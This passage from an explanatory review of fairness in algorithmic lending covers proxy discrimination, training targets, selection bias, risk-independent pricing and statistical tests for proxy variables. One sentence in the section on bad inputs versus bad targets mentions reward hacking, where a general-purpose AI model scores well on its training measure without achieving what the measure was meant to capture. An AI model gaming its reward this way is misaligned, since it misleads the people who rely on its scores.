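The correction also does not make the groups' average predictions equal. It narrows the gap from 1.25 points to about 0.42. The remaining gap exists because group members more often have the phone, which slightly predicts default in its own right. Yang and Dobbie consider this kind of gap acceptable because it reflects differences in the inputs rather than different treatment of similar people. The method will not satisfy someone who objects to the disparity itself.

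### Whether a lender may train on race

To remove race from the predictions, the lender has to use race while building the model, which is legally risky. Yang and Dobbie argue that this should be lawful under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In their view, the guarantee forbids treating people differently because of race, and the finished model gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in race. They add that courts do not treat every official use of race as suspect, and have allowed the census to ask about it and the police to include it in descriptions of suspects. A ban on using race in training would also defeat its own purpose, because it would leave the proxy effects in place.

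Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic. They expect courts to treat fairness methods that use race as "algorithmic affirmative action". In university admissions cases, judges had increasingly demanded that schools consider each applicant individually, and had rejected formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina has made Ho and Xiang's expectation more plausible. Prince and Schwarcz, who discuss the same method, concede that in a real sense it discriminates explicitly to prevent the effects of discrimination.

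Yang and Dobbie have the stronger argument about what the method does, since no applicant's score depends on their own race. But the fitting step computes a numerical weight for race, and a court that objects to such weights in principle may not care that the lender neutralises it afterwards. Their argument also concerns the Constitution, which restrains governments, while private lenders answer mainly to the credit statutes, so a private lender could not rely on the argument even if a court accepted it. The method is probably easier to defend for age, since federal rules already make a partial exception for it.

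In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody who used either method in practice. The closest case in their survey was a Pennsylvania sentencing tool. The state's sentencing commission found that race and county predicted reoffending, but left both out of the risk scale. It reported that it had statistically controlled for them when estimating the other factors.

Using a protected characteristic in training does not always reduce a model's reliance on proxies. A lender could instead train a model to approve men and women at equal rates without using sex as an input to the finished model. If women's approval rate would otherwise be lower, the model can equalize the rates only by favoring inputs that are more common among women, whether or not they predict repayment. A man with those inputs benefits, and a woman without them may lose out. This training encourages the use of proxies for sex, the opposite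 of what Pope and Sydnor intended.

### Flexible models with many inputs

In a model with hundreds of inputs, there may be no single weight to inspect, but the result has a more general form. Let X now stand for all the inputs together, and let f be a function of any shape:

default = f(X) + cZ

The most accurate prediction that a blind model can make is then

f(X) + c × (the chance that Z = 1, given X)

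In the phone example, that chance is 0.2 without the phone and 0.6 with it, which gives 5% and 8% as before. Fitting the model to the defaults captures the second term without a separate step to estimate this chance, because the term is part of the pattern that fits the defaults best. As the inputs identify the group more accurately, the blind model's predictions get closer to those of a model that uses Z.

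Many weak proxies can together identify a group well, even if no single one looks suspicious. Suppose two groups are equally large and each of a set of unrelated signals is present in 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Guessing a person's group from one signal is right 60% of the time. Using the majority of 11 signals raises that to 75%, and using 101 raises it to about 98%. Real inputs overlap, so accuracy grows more slowly than this.

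If deleting a characteristic barely reduces a model's accuracy, that gives lenders little assurance that its influence is gone. Yang and Dobbie report that the researchers who built a tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients left out race and found only a trivial difference in accuracy. Perhaps race added nothing to the prediction once the other inputs were known. But accuracy would also have barely changed if the other inputs identified race so well that the tool didn't need it as a separate input.

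The correction is harder to apply to these models too. Where the group's effect varies with the other inputs, plugging in an average Z may not work, and the lender then has to score each applicant as a member and as a non-member, and average the two predictions. If the model also penalizes large weights and the penalty shrinks the weight on Z, inputs that correlate with Z can pick up some of its effect, so including Z in the fit no longer guarantees that the other weights are free of that effect.

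### Flexibility or inference about race

A more flexible model could therefore widen racial gaps by inferring race more accurately, or by estimating f better without inferring race.

Suppose that 300 borrowers are divided equally among low, middle and high incomes, with default rates of 14%, 5% and 2%, and that at each income level the rate is the same inside and outside a protected group. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 13%, 7% and 1%. A flexible model predicts all three correctly, so its predictions are one percentage point higher than the line's for low and high incomes and two points lower for middle incomes. If the protected group has 100 people, 70 with low incomes, 20 with middle and 10 with high, its average predicted risk rises by 0.4 points when the lender switches to the flexible model. The average for everyone else falls by 0.2 points. The switch widens the gap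 between the two groups even though group membership doesn't help predict default once income is known.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, tried to separate these two effects in data on US mortgages. They predicted default with traditional logistic regressions and with machine learning, mainly random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning. When the researchers put the predictions into a simple model of a competitive credit market, differences in interest rates grew both between and within racial groups.

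Fuster and colleagues compared versions of the models with and without race to separate the effect of inferring race from the effect of flexibility. Adding race to the traditional model shows how much accuracy it lost without that information. If the machine-learning model still predicts better when both models have race, the remaining advantage must come from flexibility, because neither model needs to infer race. Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes primarily to flexibility.

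This affects the choice of remedy, because Pope and Sydnor's correction removes only the weight that inputs gain by standing in for the group. In the income example they gain none, so the correction would leave the wider gap untouched. However, the mortgage result may not carry over to alternative data. Mortgage lenders mostly use inputs such as income, loan size and credit score, while a lender with thousands of behavioural variables has many more ways to identify a group.

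### How much credit data reveal about sex

One way to measure how well a set of inputs can stand in for a protected characteristic is to train a second model to predict that characteristic from them. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, did this for sex with a public dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. They trained logistic regressions and more flexible models based on decision trees, some on financial data alone and some with age, education and marital status added.

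The best of these models had an AUC of 0.65, meaning that, given a random man and a random woman, it could tell which was which 65% of the time. Models that included age and marital status did better than those with only financial data, so the financial data alone probably reveal less about sex than this figure suggests. Age was the most useful demographic input, and the credit limit and latest bill were especially useful among the financial ones.

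Even a modest AUC of 0.65 can distort a weight. The phone in the earlier example identifies the protected group with an AUC of about 0.71, which was enough to triple the phone's weight. The distortion also depends on c. If men and women with the same financial records default equally often, inferring sex does not improve a blind model's predictions, however easy the inference is.

Navya and colleagues conclude that the default models contain hidden bias that standard fairness tests miss, since all the models passed tests comparing outcomes for men and women. Their evidence shows that the inputs contain information about sex, but not that the default models use it. They also found that age and marital status affected predictions differently for men and women, but this could happen in a model that doesn't use information about sex, for example if the men and women in the data differ in age.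 A more direct test would be to fit the default model with and without sex as an input and see which of the other weights change.

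## What the model is trained to predict, and how that target misleads it

The corrections for race and sex adjusted the model's inputs but not the record of who defaulted. A lender decides what goes into that record before fitting any weights, and correcting the inputs can't fix a poor decision.

A lender wants to make profitable loans on acceptable grounds. Its profit from a borrower is roughly

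interest and fees − losses from default − running costs + profit from later loans.

Much of what a lender wants to know takes years to observe, so it trains the model to predict an earlier outcome, such as whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within 18 months. Someone who falls behind in the third month, catches up and then takes out five more loans may be labeled a defaulter in the training data, yet be one of the lender's best customers.

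### Early default as a stand-in for profit

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British company that made small loans at interest rates averaging about 600% a year. Loan examiners, not a model, decided which first-time applicants to accept. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Later profit did not affect their pay. Rewarding long-run results would have been hard for the company because six-month turnover among examiners was 62%.

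Yet the company made most of its money later. After a month in good standing, a borrower could top the loan back up to its original amount, and many customers returned for new loans. Repayment of the first loan accounted for only about 25% of the variation in long-run profit, while the number of loans a customer took out explained 41%.

The researchers tested whether examiners held some groups to a higher standard by comparing the profit on marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. If the standard is the same for everyone, marginal applicants from every group should be about equally profitable. The company assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation, so lenient and strict examiners saw similar people. Suppose a lenient examiner and a strict one each see 100 applicants. The lenient one lends to 70 and the strict one to 60, and the lenient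 one's loans earn £2,000 more in total. The ten extra loans therefore earn £200 each on average.

Dobbie and colleagues applied this logic to 45,507 applications and 254 examiners. Over the long run, marginal applicants born in Britain brought in £197 each, and marginal immigrants brought in £570 more. Marginal younger applicants averaged £340, and marginal older applicants brought in £348 more. There was no detectable difference between men and women, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of £200.

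The researchers' explanation is that the bonus rewarded a short-run result that understated the value of some groups. In their model,

short-run result = β × long-run profit + noise,

where β can differ between groups. An examiner approves a loan if b × β × (expected long-run profit) is at least t, where b is the bonus rate and t is the examiner's cost of approving it. The applicant therefore needs an expected long-run profit of at least t/(bβ). If t/b is £100 and β is 0.5 for applicants born in Britain, they need £200. If β is 0.125 for immigrants, they need £800, even if the examiner has no prejudice at all. If β were the same for both groups, the bonus might still lead examiners to refuse too many people, but it would not favour either group.

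Other results fit this account. Marginal immigrant applicants defaulted on their first loans about as often as marginal applicants born in Britain, so the examiners seem to have applied one standard to early default. The evidence on age is weaker. Marginal older applicants defaulted 14.4 percentage points less often than younger ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, with a standard error of 10.4 points.

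The examiners' refusals also tracked early default rather than profit. Compared with the most lenient fifth of examiners, the next fifth refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants. This lowered the default rate by 2.3 points, whereas refusing people at random would have lowered it by about 0.2. But it reduced profit by £29 per applicant, which was worse than refusing at random. Dobbie and colleagues call the examiners nearly as good as a machine-learning model at avoiding defaults, which is generous, since the model could have lowered the rate by 4.8 points with the same number of refusals.

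It is less clear why immigrants and older people were more likely to default early at a given level of long-run profit. They may have had less cash to fall back on, so that an unexpected bill caused a missed payment even when they would have been good customers over two years. The researchers lacked the data on income and spending to check this. Prejudice seems less likely, because the company matched immigrants with examiners of the same background.

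Better input data would not fix this failure, because a model that predicted early default more accurately would refuse the same profitable people more reliably. Changing the target helped much more. A model trained on long-run profit, using the same application data, could have made the 8.5 points of extra refusals while raising profit by £38 per applicant. Without nationality, age and sex as inputs, it could still have raised profit by £33. The researchers found no sign that its predictions were biased against any of the groups.

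With a longer-term target, the company had to watch a customer for a year or two to learn what the customer was worth, and by then its applicants or the economy might have changed. A mortgage lender could wait decades to learn the same about a borrower.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Any target that depends on repayment is missing for the people a lender refused. Suppose a lender has always refused applicants with less than two years of credit history. Among those it accepted, 12% of people with two to four years of history defaulted, and 9% of people with four to six years did. A straight line through these figures predicts a 15% default rate for people with less than two years. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted rate is above 13%, it will keep refusing all of them.

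Suppose their true default rate is 10%, because many of them are recent immigrants with steady jobs. The lender can't discover the mistake from its own data, and its next model will learn from a sample missing the same group. The German furniture shop had a milder form of this problem because it accepted some applicants without a bureau score, but only about a tenth of them.

Past decisions can also mislead a model about people the lender did accept. Suppose 1,000 applicants have recently changed jobs and 1,000 have not. Loan officers accept everyone who has not changed jobs, and 8% of them default. They accept only 200 of the job changers, choosing those who show proof of savings, and 5% of these default. If nobody records the savings, job changers default less often in the data than people who kept their jobs, and the model learns to treat a job change as a good sign. It predicts 50 defaults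 if the lender accepts all 1,000 job changers. If the 800 whom the officers refused would have defaulted at 24%, the total would be 202, made up of 192 from that group and 10 from the original 200.

Better inputs would fix part of this problem. If the data included savings, the model would learn that job changers with savings are safe, instead of treating the job change itself as a sign of safety. But it would still have no loan outcomes for job changers without savings, just as it has none for the people with short credit histories, and more information about the applicants can't supply those outcomes.

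The most direct remedy is to lend to some people the model would refuse, even though the lender expects to lose money on those loans. If the lender in the first example accepted 400 randomly chosen applicants with short histories, it would expect 60 defaults at its predicted rate of 15%, and 40 if the true rate were 10%. With a true rate of 15%, it would see 40 or fewer defaults less than 1% of the time, so the experiment would probably distinguish the two rates.

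Dobbie and colleagues found a cheaper substitute by comparing examiners who differed in leniency. They started with the applicants whom the most lenient examiners had accepted, used the model to simulate refusing some of them, and compared the remaining loans with those that stricter examiners had approved. This works because the rotation gave all the examiners similar applicants. But it can only test rules stricter than those of the most lenient examiners, since nobody knows how loans to the people they refused would have turned out.

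That limit affects the study's estimate that the company would have earned 21% more per applicant by using the profit model. The researchers had to estimate profits for people who never borrowed. They assumed that their model predicted these profits perfectly and that the examiners had no useful information beyond what was in the data. The comparison between lenient and strict examiners doesn't depend on either assumption, so it is better evidence that the target was the problem.

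Auditors also lack repayment data for loans that were never made. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had every risk variable that a large American online lending platform used, but they could observe repayment only on the 79,251 funded loans in their sample.

### Copying past decisions

A lender can avoid the problem of missing repayment data by training the model to predict its loan officers' decisions instead. Every past application has a decision, including those that were refused, and a new lender doesn't have to wait two years to see who defaults. The student lender Earnest, for example, built a model to replicate earlier decisions.

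The fitting procedure is the same as before, except that the outcome is now 1 if an officer approved the application. The model will therefore give weight to anything that correlates with approval, whatever the officers' reasons were. Suppose officers approve 80% of applicants outside a protected group and 70% of equally creditworthy applicants inside it. As in the earlier example, the group makes up 60% of the people with a certain phone and 20% of the people without it. The phone has nothing to do with repayment, and the officers don't consider it, but the approval rate is 74% for people with the phone and 78% for people without it. A blind model trained on these decisions will score applicants with the phone four percentage points lower.

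The best-known case comes from outside lending. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program written to reproduce its selectors' choices. The program agreed with the selectors at least 90% of the time, so it worked very well by the school's own measure. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how it gave lower scores to women and to people with non-European names.

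A model that imitates human decisions can also copy reasons unrelated to prejudice. A model trained to imitate the British examiners would have learned to hold immigrants to a higher standard because of a bonus scheme that appears nowhere in the application data. At that company, married applicants were 8.3 percentage points less likely to get a loan than single applicants who looked similar on paper. The model would probably reproduce much of that difference too, whether or not married people were worse customers.

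Better inputs make this failure worse, because they let the model match the officers' decisions more closely, including those made for bad reasons. Testing the model on held-out applications won't reveal the failure if the test also measures agreement with the officers. The lender has to compare the model's decisions with repayment, but it has no repayment data for the people it refused.

### Profit and the price a borrower will accept

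If early default is too narrow a target, a lender might train directly on profit. Some lenders already predict more than default. Upstart, for instance, also predicts early repayment, which reduces the interest a loan earns. But profit depends on price as well as risk, so a model can raise profit by finding people who will accept a high price.

Suppose a lender can offer a loan at 9% or 11%. After expected losses, it makes $300 at the lower rate and $500 at the higher one. Two kinds of applicants are equally likely to default, but one kind compares offers and the other takes the first one:

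| Applicant | Chance of accepting 9% | Expected profit at 9% | Chance of accepting 11% | Expected profit at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares offers | 80% | $240 | 30% | $150 |
| Takes the first offer | 80% | $240 | 70% | $350 |

A model that maximises profit will offer loans at 9% to people who compare offers and 11% to people who don't. If 60% of a protected group and 30% of everyone else take the first offer, perhaps because the group's members have few banks where they live, the average rate will be 10.2% inside the group and 9.6% outside it, even though their risk is identical.

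Researchers can look for such gaps in the American mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many mortgages against default and charge fees that depend mainly on the borrower's credit score and down payment. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. Lenders pass on most of the credit risk, so if they charge different interest rates to borrowers who pose the same risk to the guarantor, the difference is hard to attribute to risk.

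Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, both on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and on FHA loans, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gap was about the same at fintech lenders as at others. For FHA loans, it was smaller at fintech lenders in 2009–2015 and, among refinancings, in 2018–2019.

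These figures are sensitive to the data and method. The 2019 working paper version put the cost at $765 million and reported gaps of 0.079 percentage points on home purchase loans and 0.036 points on refinancings. On a $300,000 mortgage, 0.079 points comes to about $240 in the first year.

Economists also dispute whether a higher interest rate means a worse deal. American borrowers can pay an up-front fee, called discount points, to lower their rate. If minority borrowers buy fewer points, they will pay higher rates but less up front. Bhutta and Hizmo, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), argue that this may explain the apparent gaps in FHA loan rates. Their data cover only FHA loans, so this explanation is less well supported for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

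Even if the gaps are real, they don't show that any lender trained a model on willingness to pay, because Bartlett and colleagues observed the rates and not how lenders set them. The similar gap at fintech lenders does suggest that removing loan officers is not enough to eliminate it. Weaker competition could explain the concentration in minority neighbourhoods, but so could other factors.

American courts have not accepted customers' willingness to pay as an excuse for such gaps. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank*, Black homeowners challenged a mortgage lender that calculated a rate from each customer's credit record and then let its sales staff and brokers add charges unrelated to risk. Countrywide argued that it was only charging what people would pay after negotiation. Judge Gertner (2008) called this argument troubling in her *Memorandum and Order re* Countrywide's motion to dismiss. She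 wrote that Congress had passed the discrimination laws precisely because the market did not correct discrimination by itself. She cited two earlier cases in which courts had let similar claims about car dealers' mark-ups proceed against the finance arms of Ford and Chrysler.

These rulings have limits as precedents. Gertner was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume the homeowners' allegations were true. Later plaintiffs had trouble suing as a group. In 2012, the same federal court withdrew class status from borrowers with a similar complaint against another mortgage lender, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *U.S. District Court Sides with Lender in Disparate Impact Case* (2012).

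The rulings also concerned prices set at people's discretion rather than by a formula. Coots and colleagues report that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as justifying unequal lending outcomes, and they expect the same rule to cover pricing algorithms, though nobody had yet litigated the point. An algorithm would be easier to challenge in one way. Countrywide could argue that leaving prices to its sales staff was "no policy at all", but that argument would not be open to a lender that sets prices by formula.

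In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the impact test from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective from July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading of the law. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to overturn the changes. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so it matters most for personal loans and other credit unrelated to housing.

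Better input data would make a profit target more harmful, because more detail about borrowers helps the model identify those who won't shop around. A lender can avoid this by predicting default and adding the same margin for everyone, or by leaving the chance that a borrower accepts the offer out of the pricing model's objective.

This also complicates the remedy for the British lender. Its examiners could not set interest rates, so a model trained on long-run profit would not have charged immigrants more. But it would have favoured people who keep borrowing at 600% interest. Dobbie and colleagues could not say whether those customers would have been better off without the loans.

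### A bad input or a bad target

In the earlier phone example, the lender's target, default, was sound, but the phone was a bad input because two thirds of its weight came from its correlation with a protected group. Someone who knew the group labels could detect this and correct the weight without changing the target.

Income instability could be a legitimate input even when the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose unstable income caused some of the British lender's best long-run customers to miss early payments. A lender can reasonably ask about it, and it might predict early default equally well among immigrants and people born in Britain, in which case it would pass a test for proxies. Adding it would even raise the model's AUC for early default. The harm would show up only when someone compared the model's decisions with an outcome it was not trained on, such as profit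 over two years. Reward hacking, in which a general-purpose model scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, is also hard to detect from the score alone.

A model can have both faults. If a lender trains its model to maximise profit, the model may give weight to an applicant's neighbourhood partly because it signals race and partly because it signals how few banks compete there. Pope and Sydnor's correction would remove the weight due to race, but the lender would still charge people more because they have few other places to borrow.

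## Testing input variables for proxies

After choosing a target, a lender must decide which inputs the model may use. Simple tests show whether an input could reveal a protected characteristic, and more demanding tests show whether the model's predictions depend on that information.

### Manual review

Most lenders start by reading the list of inputs. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people about how lenders check their models. Reviewers remove protected characteristics and obvious stand-ins for them, then consider whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Many institutions keep a red list of forbidden variables, a yellow list of variables that need more analysis and a green list of those with a clear link to credit.

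A reviewer would easily recognise attendance at a women's college as a proxy for sex, but the method works less well for behavioural signals. Typing in lower case has no obvious link to race or sex, and a reviewer who wants to keep that variable can always suggest that people who type carelessly also manage money carelessly.

Lenders therefore follow up with statistical tests, usually looking for variables that are highly correlated with a protected characteristic. Regulators have not told them what level of correlation is too high, and practices vary widely. One interviewee said that lenders mostly test for race and sex because regulators have been satisfied with that, although the law also protects other characteristics.

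### Correlation and mutual information

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It also works for categories, such as occupation, and for relationships that aren't straight lines.

Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for 48,842 people in data from the 1994 US census. The best stand-in for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, with a score of 0.271. A perfect stand-in would have scored about 0.64 on these data, so the variable looks like a mediocre proxy. The underlying counts give a different impression:

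| Relationship to householder | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

The variable reveals sex almost perfectly for husbands and wives, who make up 45% of the sample, but reveals very little for most of the others. The score averages over both groups.

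Courts may care about a link between an input variable and a protected trait even if it holds for only some people. A British council gave free entry to its swimming pool to anyone over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Pension status is a weak predictor of sex among swimmers overall, but between the ages of 60 and 64 it separates women from men exactly. British judges treat this as a classic case of direct discrimination. Similarly, where same-sex couples can't marry, being married rules out being in a same-sex couple, but being single is much less informative.

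### A test for local pockets

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for variables that give away group membership only at certain values. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test divides a variable into regions, such as single categories or ranges of numbers, and finds the region where the protected group's share is highest. It flags the variable if that share is at least

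T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp).

Here p is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, measured as how many times more common the region must be among group members than among other applicants. If p is 0.2 and B is 19, T is 3.8/4.6, or 0.826. Among 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them in the group, a region with 1,000 applicants would have to contain at least 826 group members.

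A fixed threshold would be simpler but would treat groups unequally. Flagging any region with a 95% share would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%. For a group that makes up 3%, it would require a B of about 614, so almost nothing would count as a proxy for membership of a small minority.

For a numerical variable, the lender must also decide how finely to divide the range. Narrower regions reveal smaller pockets with a high share, but some will have a high share by chance. Sharma suggests comparing T with the lower end of the share's margin of error. If the lender has only estimates of race, these pull the measured shares towards the average, so the lender has to lower T.

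Sharma tried the test on simulated variables, with 10,000 records and a group share of 0.2. One variable had a smooth relationship with group membership. Another had a pocket in the middle of its range, covering a tenth of the records, where the group was concentrated. A third was a yes-or-no variable that was "yes" for only 1% of people, most of them group members. These are the average results when the true strength of evidence was 40:

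| Simulated variable | Highest group share | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth relationship | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

All three shares are above 0.826, so the test flags all three variables. The pocket lies near the middle of the range, so the average value is about the same inside and outside the group, and correlation doesn't detect it. The AUC is close to chance because Sharma calculated it by ranking people from low to high on the variable, and neither end of the range contains many group members.

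The comparison is slightly unfair to the older measures. Mutual information did respond to the pocket, though barely to the rare value. A classifier that learned where the pocket was would have had an AUC of about 0.72. Sharma's test can also miss proxies whose strength is near its threshold. When the true strength was 19, exactly what the test required, the average shares were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, all too low to be flagged.

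On the census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged birth in the Philippines, China, India and several other countries as a proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above birth in any of those countries, because US birth is common and is evidence that someone is not Asian or Pacific Islander. A flag doesn't settle the legal question, however. Weerts and colleagues note that the EU's top court has refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

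The lender chooses B. Sharma suggests using the strength of evidence for variables the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups, as a reference point. This is practical, but it makes current practice the standard for judging new variables, so it can't show whether current practice is acceptable.

### Adjusting a variable instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete a variable once they decide it is a proxy, and lose whatever legitimate information it carried. Sharma suggests altering it instead. For length of credit history, a lender could cap the longest histories so that they no longer reveal age. The general method adds a correction to each applicant's value, calculated from the applicant's other inputs. Training chooses the corrections that minimise

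(highest group share)² + λ × (average squared correction).

A larger λ keeps the variable closer to its original values but removes less information about the group. The lender needs group labels to train the adjuster but not to score applicants.

In simulations, every variable that had failed the test passed it after adjustment. When these variables were strong predictors, the model's AUC was 0.042 to 0.051 higher with the unaltered variables than without them. The adjusted versions kept 68% to 88% of that gain when a neural network calculated the corrections, and 79% to 90% when decision trees did. For weak predictors, the gain was so small that the share kept was mostly noise, ranging from 39% to 137%.

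Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. With a moderate λ, the adjuster cut the highest group share to about 16% and recovered roughly three quarters of the accuracy lost by deletion. Adding enough random noise to cut the share to 20% gave no gain over deleting education. But Sharma set B to 3 for this example. With B at 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72, and education would have passed without adjustment.

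A more basic problem is that the correction depends only on inputs that the lending model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract it and recover the original variable. Sharma measured how much the adjusted variable reveals on its own, not how much the lending model could recover by combining it with the other inputs. Some of the accuracy that the method preserves may therefore come from information it was supposed to remove.

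### Capacity and use

All the measures so far concern proxy capacity, which is what a variable could reveal. The distinction between capacity and use comes from *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), which gives the example of a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white zip codes, it is using zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code because both are suburbs, it has the same information about race but isn't using that information.

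A bank could also disguise its use of race. Suppose it offers loans to keen applicants in the white zip codes and to lukewarm ones in the Black zip codes, who will probably decline. If half the applicants in each set of zip codes are keen, the bank makes offers to both races at the same rate. Someone who saw only the offers would find no more connection with race than at the suburban lender.

Datta and colleagues look for proxies among the intermediate results of a model's calculation. They define a proxy as an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected group and that would change the decision if it were changed. The result and the group must each predict the other. Without this two-way condition, the full set of inputs would count as a proxy in almost any model, because enough inputs together can predict nearly any trait.

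The simplest way to test whether a model uses an input is to change its value for one applicant, hold everything else fixed and see whether the score changes. A change shows that the model uses the variable, but not whether the variable matters because of its link to a protected group.

### The coefficient-shift test

The coefficient-shift test distinguishes these two possibilities by fitting a model of the outcome twice, once without the protected characteristic and once with it. If a variable's weight changes, part of its original weight came from its correlation with the group. In the earlier phone example, the weight falls from 0.03 to 0.01 when group membership is added to the regression. Pope and Sydnor's correction removes the 0.02 that came from this correlation.

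Insurance regulators have taken up this test. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, trace it to a 2007 study in which the US Federal Trade Commission examined whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race or neighbourhood income in models of car insurance claims. A 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator would require life insurers to run the two regressions with estimated race, and would treat any shift in the weight of a non-traditional variable as a sign of possible unfair discrimination. New York's regulator proposed in 2024 that insurers show their variables don't serve as proxies, and Huang and Hooker argue that the same test would meet that requirement.

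The result depends heavily on which outcome the regressions predict. The Federal Trade Commission used claims, which correspond to defaults in lending, while Colorado's draft uses the insurer's own decisions on approvals and premiums. In the phone example, the blind model gives everyone with the phone a score of 8% and everyone else 5%. A regression of these scores on the phone fits them perfectly, so adding group membership doesn't shift the phone's coefficient, even though two thirds of the phone's weight in the model comes from its correlation with group membership. A test on the company's decisions can therefore clear a model that a test on actual outcomes would flag. The test on decisions finds a shift only when they depend on something that the regression omits or represents badly.

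Huang and Hooker point out another problem, in the margin of error. The usual calculation treats the two weights as if they came from separate samples. In fact both regressions use the same data, so their errors mostly move together and cancel when one weight is subtracted from the other:

variance of the shift = variance of weight 1 + variance of weight 2 − 2 × covariance.

Leaving out the last term makes the shift look far less certain than it is. Huang and Hooker applied both formulas to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher, at addresses in 923 zip codes. They tested whether the weight on a zip code's average claims cost shifted when they added an indicator for zip codes where most residents were not white. The shift was not significant at any company under the usual formula, but it was significant at all 34 under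 the corrected one. At 16 of them, the weight moved by more than 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for a shift to matter.

The 10% minimum was a judgment call, but some minimum is necessary because almost any variable will show a statistically significant shift in a large enough sample. The Illinois results are more useful for showing how the formula works than as evidence of discrimination, because the claims figures came from the state's insurance department, not from any insurer's model, and the regressions included only one other control, for being in Chicago.

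The test also needs a weight to compare for each variable. A regression has these weights, but a model built from hundreds of decision trees does not. An auditor can still fit a regression to the same data, but that regression may miss relationships that the real model uses.

### Whether a variable predicts beyond its link with the trait

A variable that gets some of its weight from a protected characteristic may also help predict repayment in its own right. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) discuss narrower definitions of a proxy that allow for this in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*. Under one definition, from Federal Reserve researchers, a variable is a proxy only if it is related to repayment solely through the protected characteristic. A lender can test this by checking whether the variable still predicts default among people of the same group, as the Federal Reserve did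 for length of credit history.

In the phone example, the phone still predicts a difference of one percentage point in default rates within each group, so it isn't a proxy by this definition. It probably is one under the looser "solely or largely" standard, because the difference among all applicants is three points. The Upstart monitor used the looser standard when it examined inputs that could predict age.

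Sharma objects that this kind of test depends on the target, so the same variable could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of early repayment. The test also ignores how strongly the variable reveals the group. These are good reasons to screen variables for how strongly they reveal the group first, especially for a lender with thousands of inputs and several models. But dependence on the target is hardly a flaw when a lender is deciding about a particular model, because a variable may get its weight from its correlation with the group for one target and not for another. A more serious practical limit is that the lender needs repayment records for enough people in each group, and it has none for applicants it refused.

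Another definition that Kumar and colleagues quote reverses the test. The lender removes the part of a variable that fundamental measures of credit risk can explain. If what is left still correlates significantly with race, using the variable is illegitimate. Zip code partly reflects wealth, so it would pass the Federal Reserve's test. In a segregated city, it would probably still correlate with race after the lender accounted for wealth, and so fail the second test. But lenders rarely observe the fundamentals. If their data on wealth are poor, some legitimate information about wealth will remain in the zip code after this adjustment and look like information about race.

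### Combinations formed inside the model

A model can also combine inputs that look harmless individually into a proxy. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Neither the school nor the graduation year alone reveals much about an applicant's sex, but anyone who graduated from the school before that year is a man.

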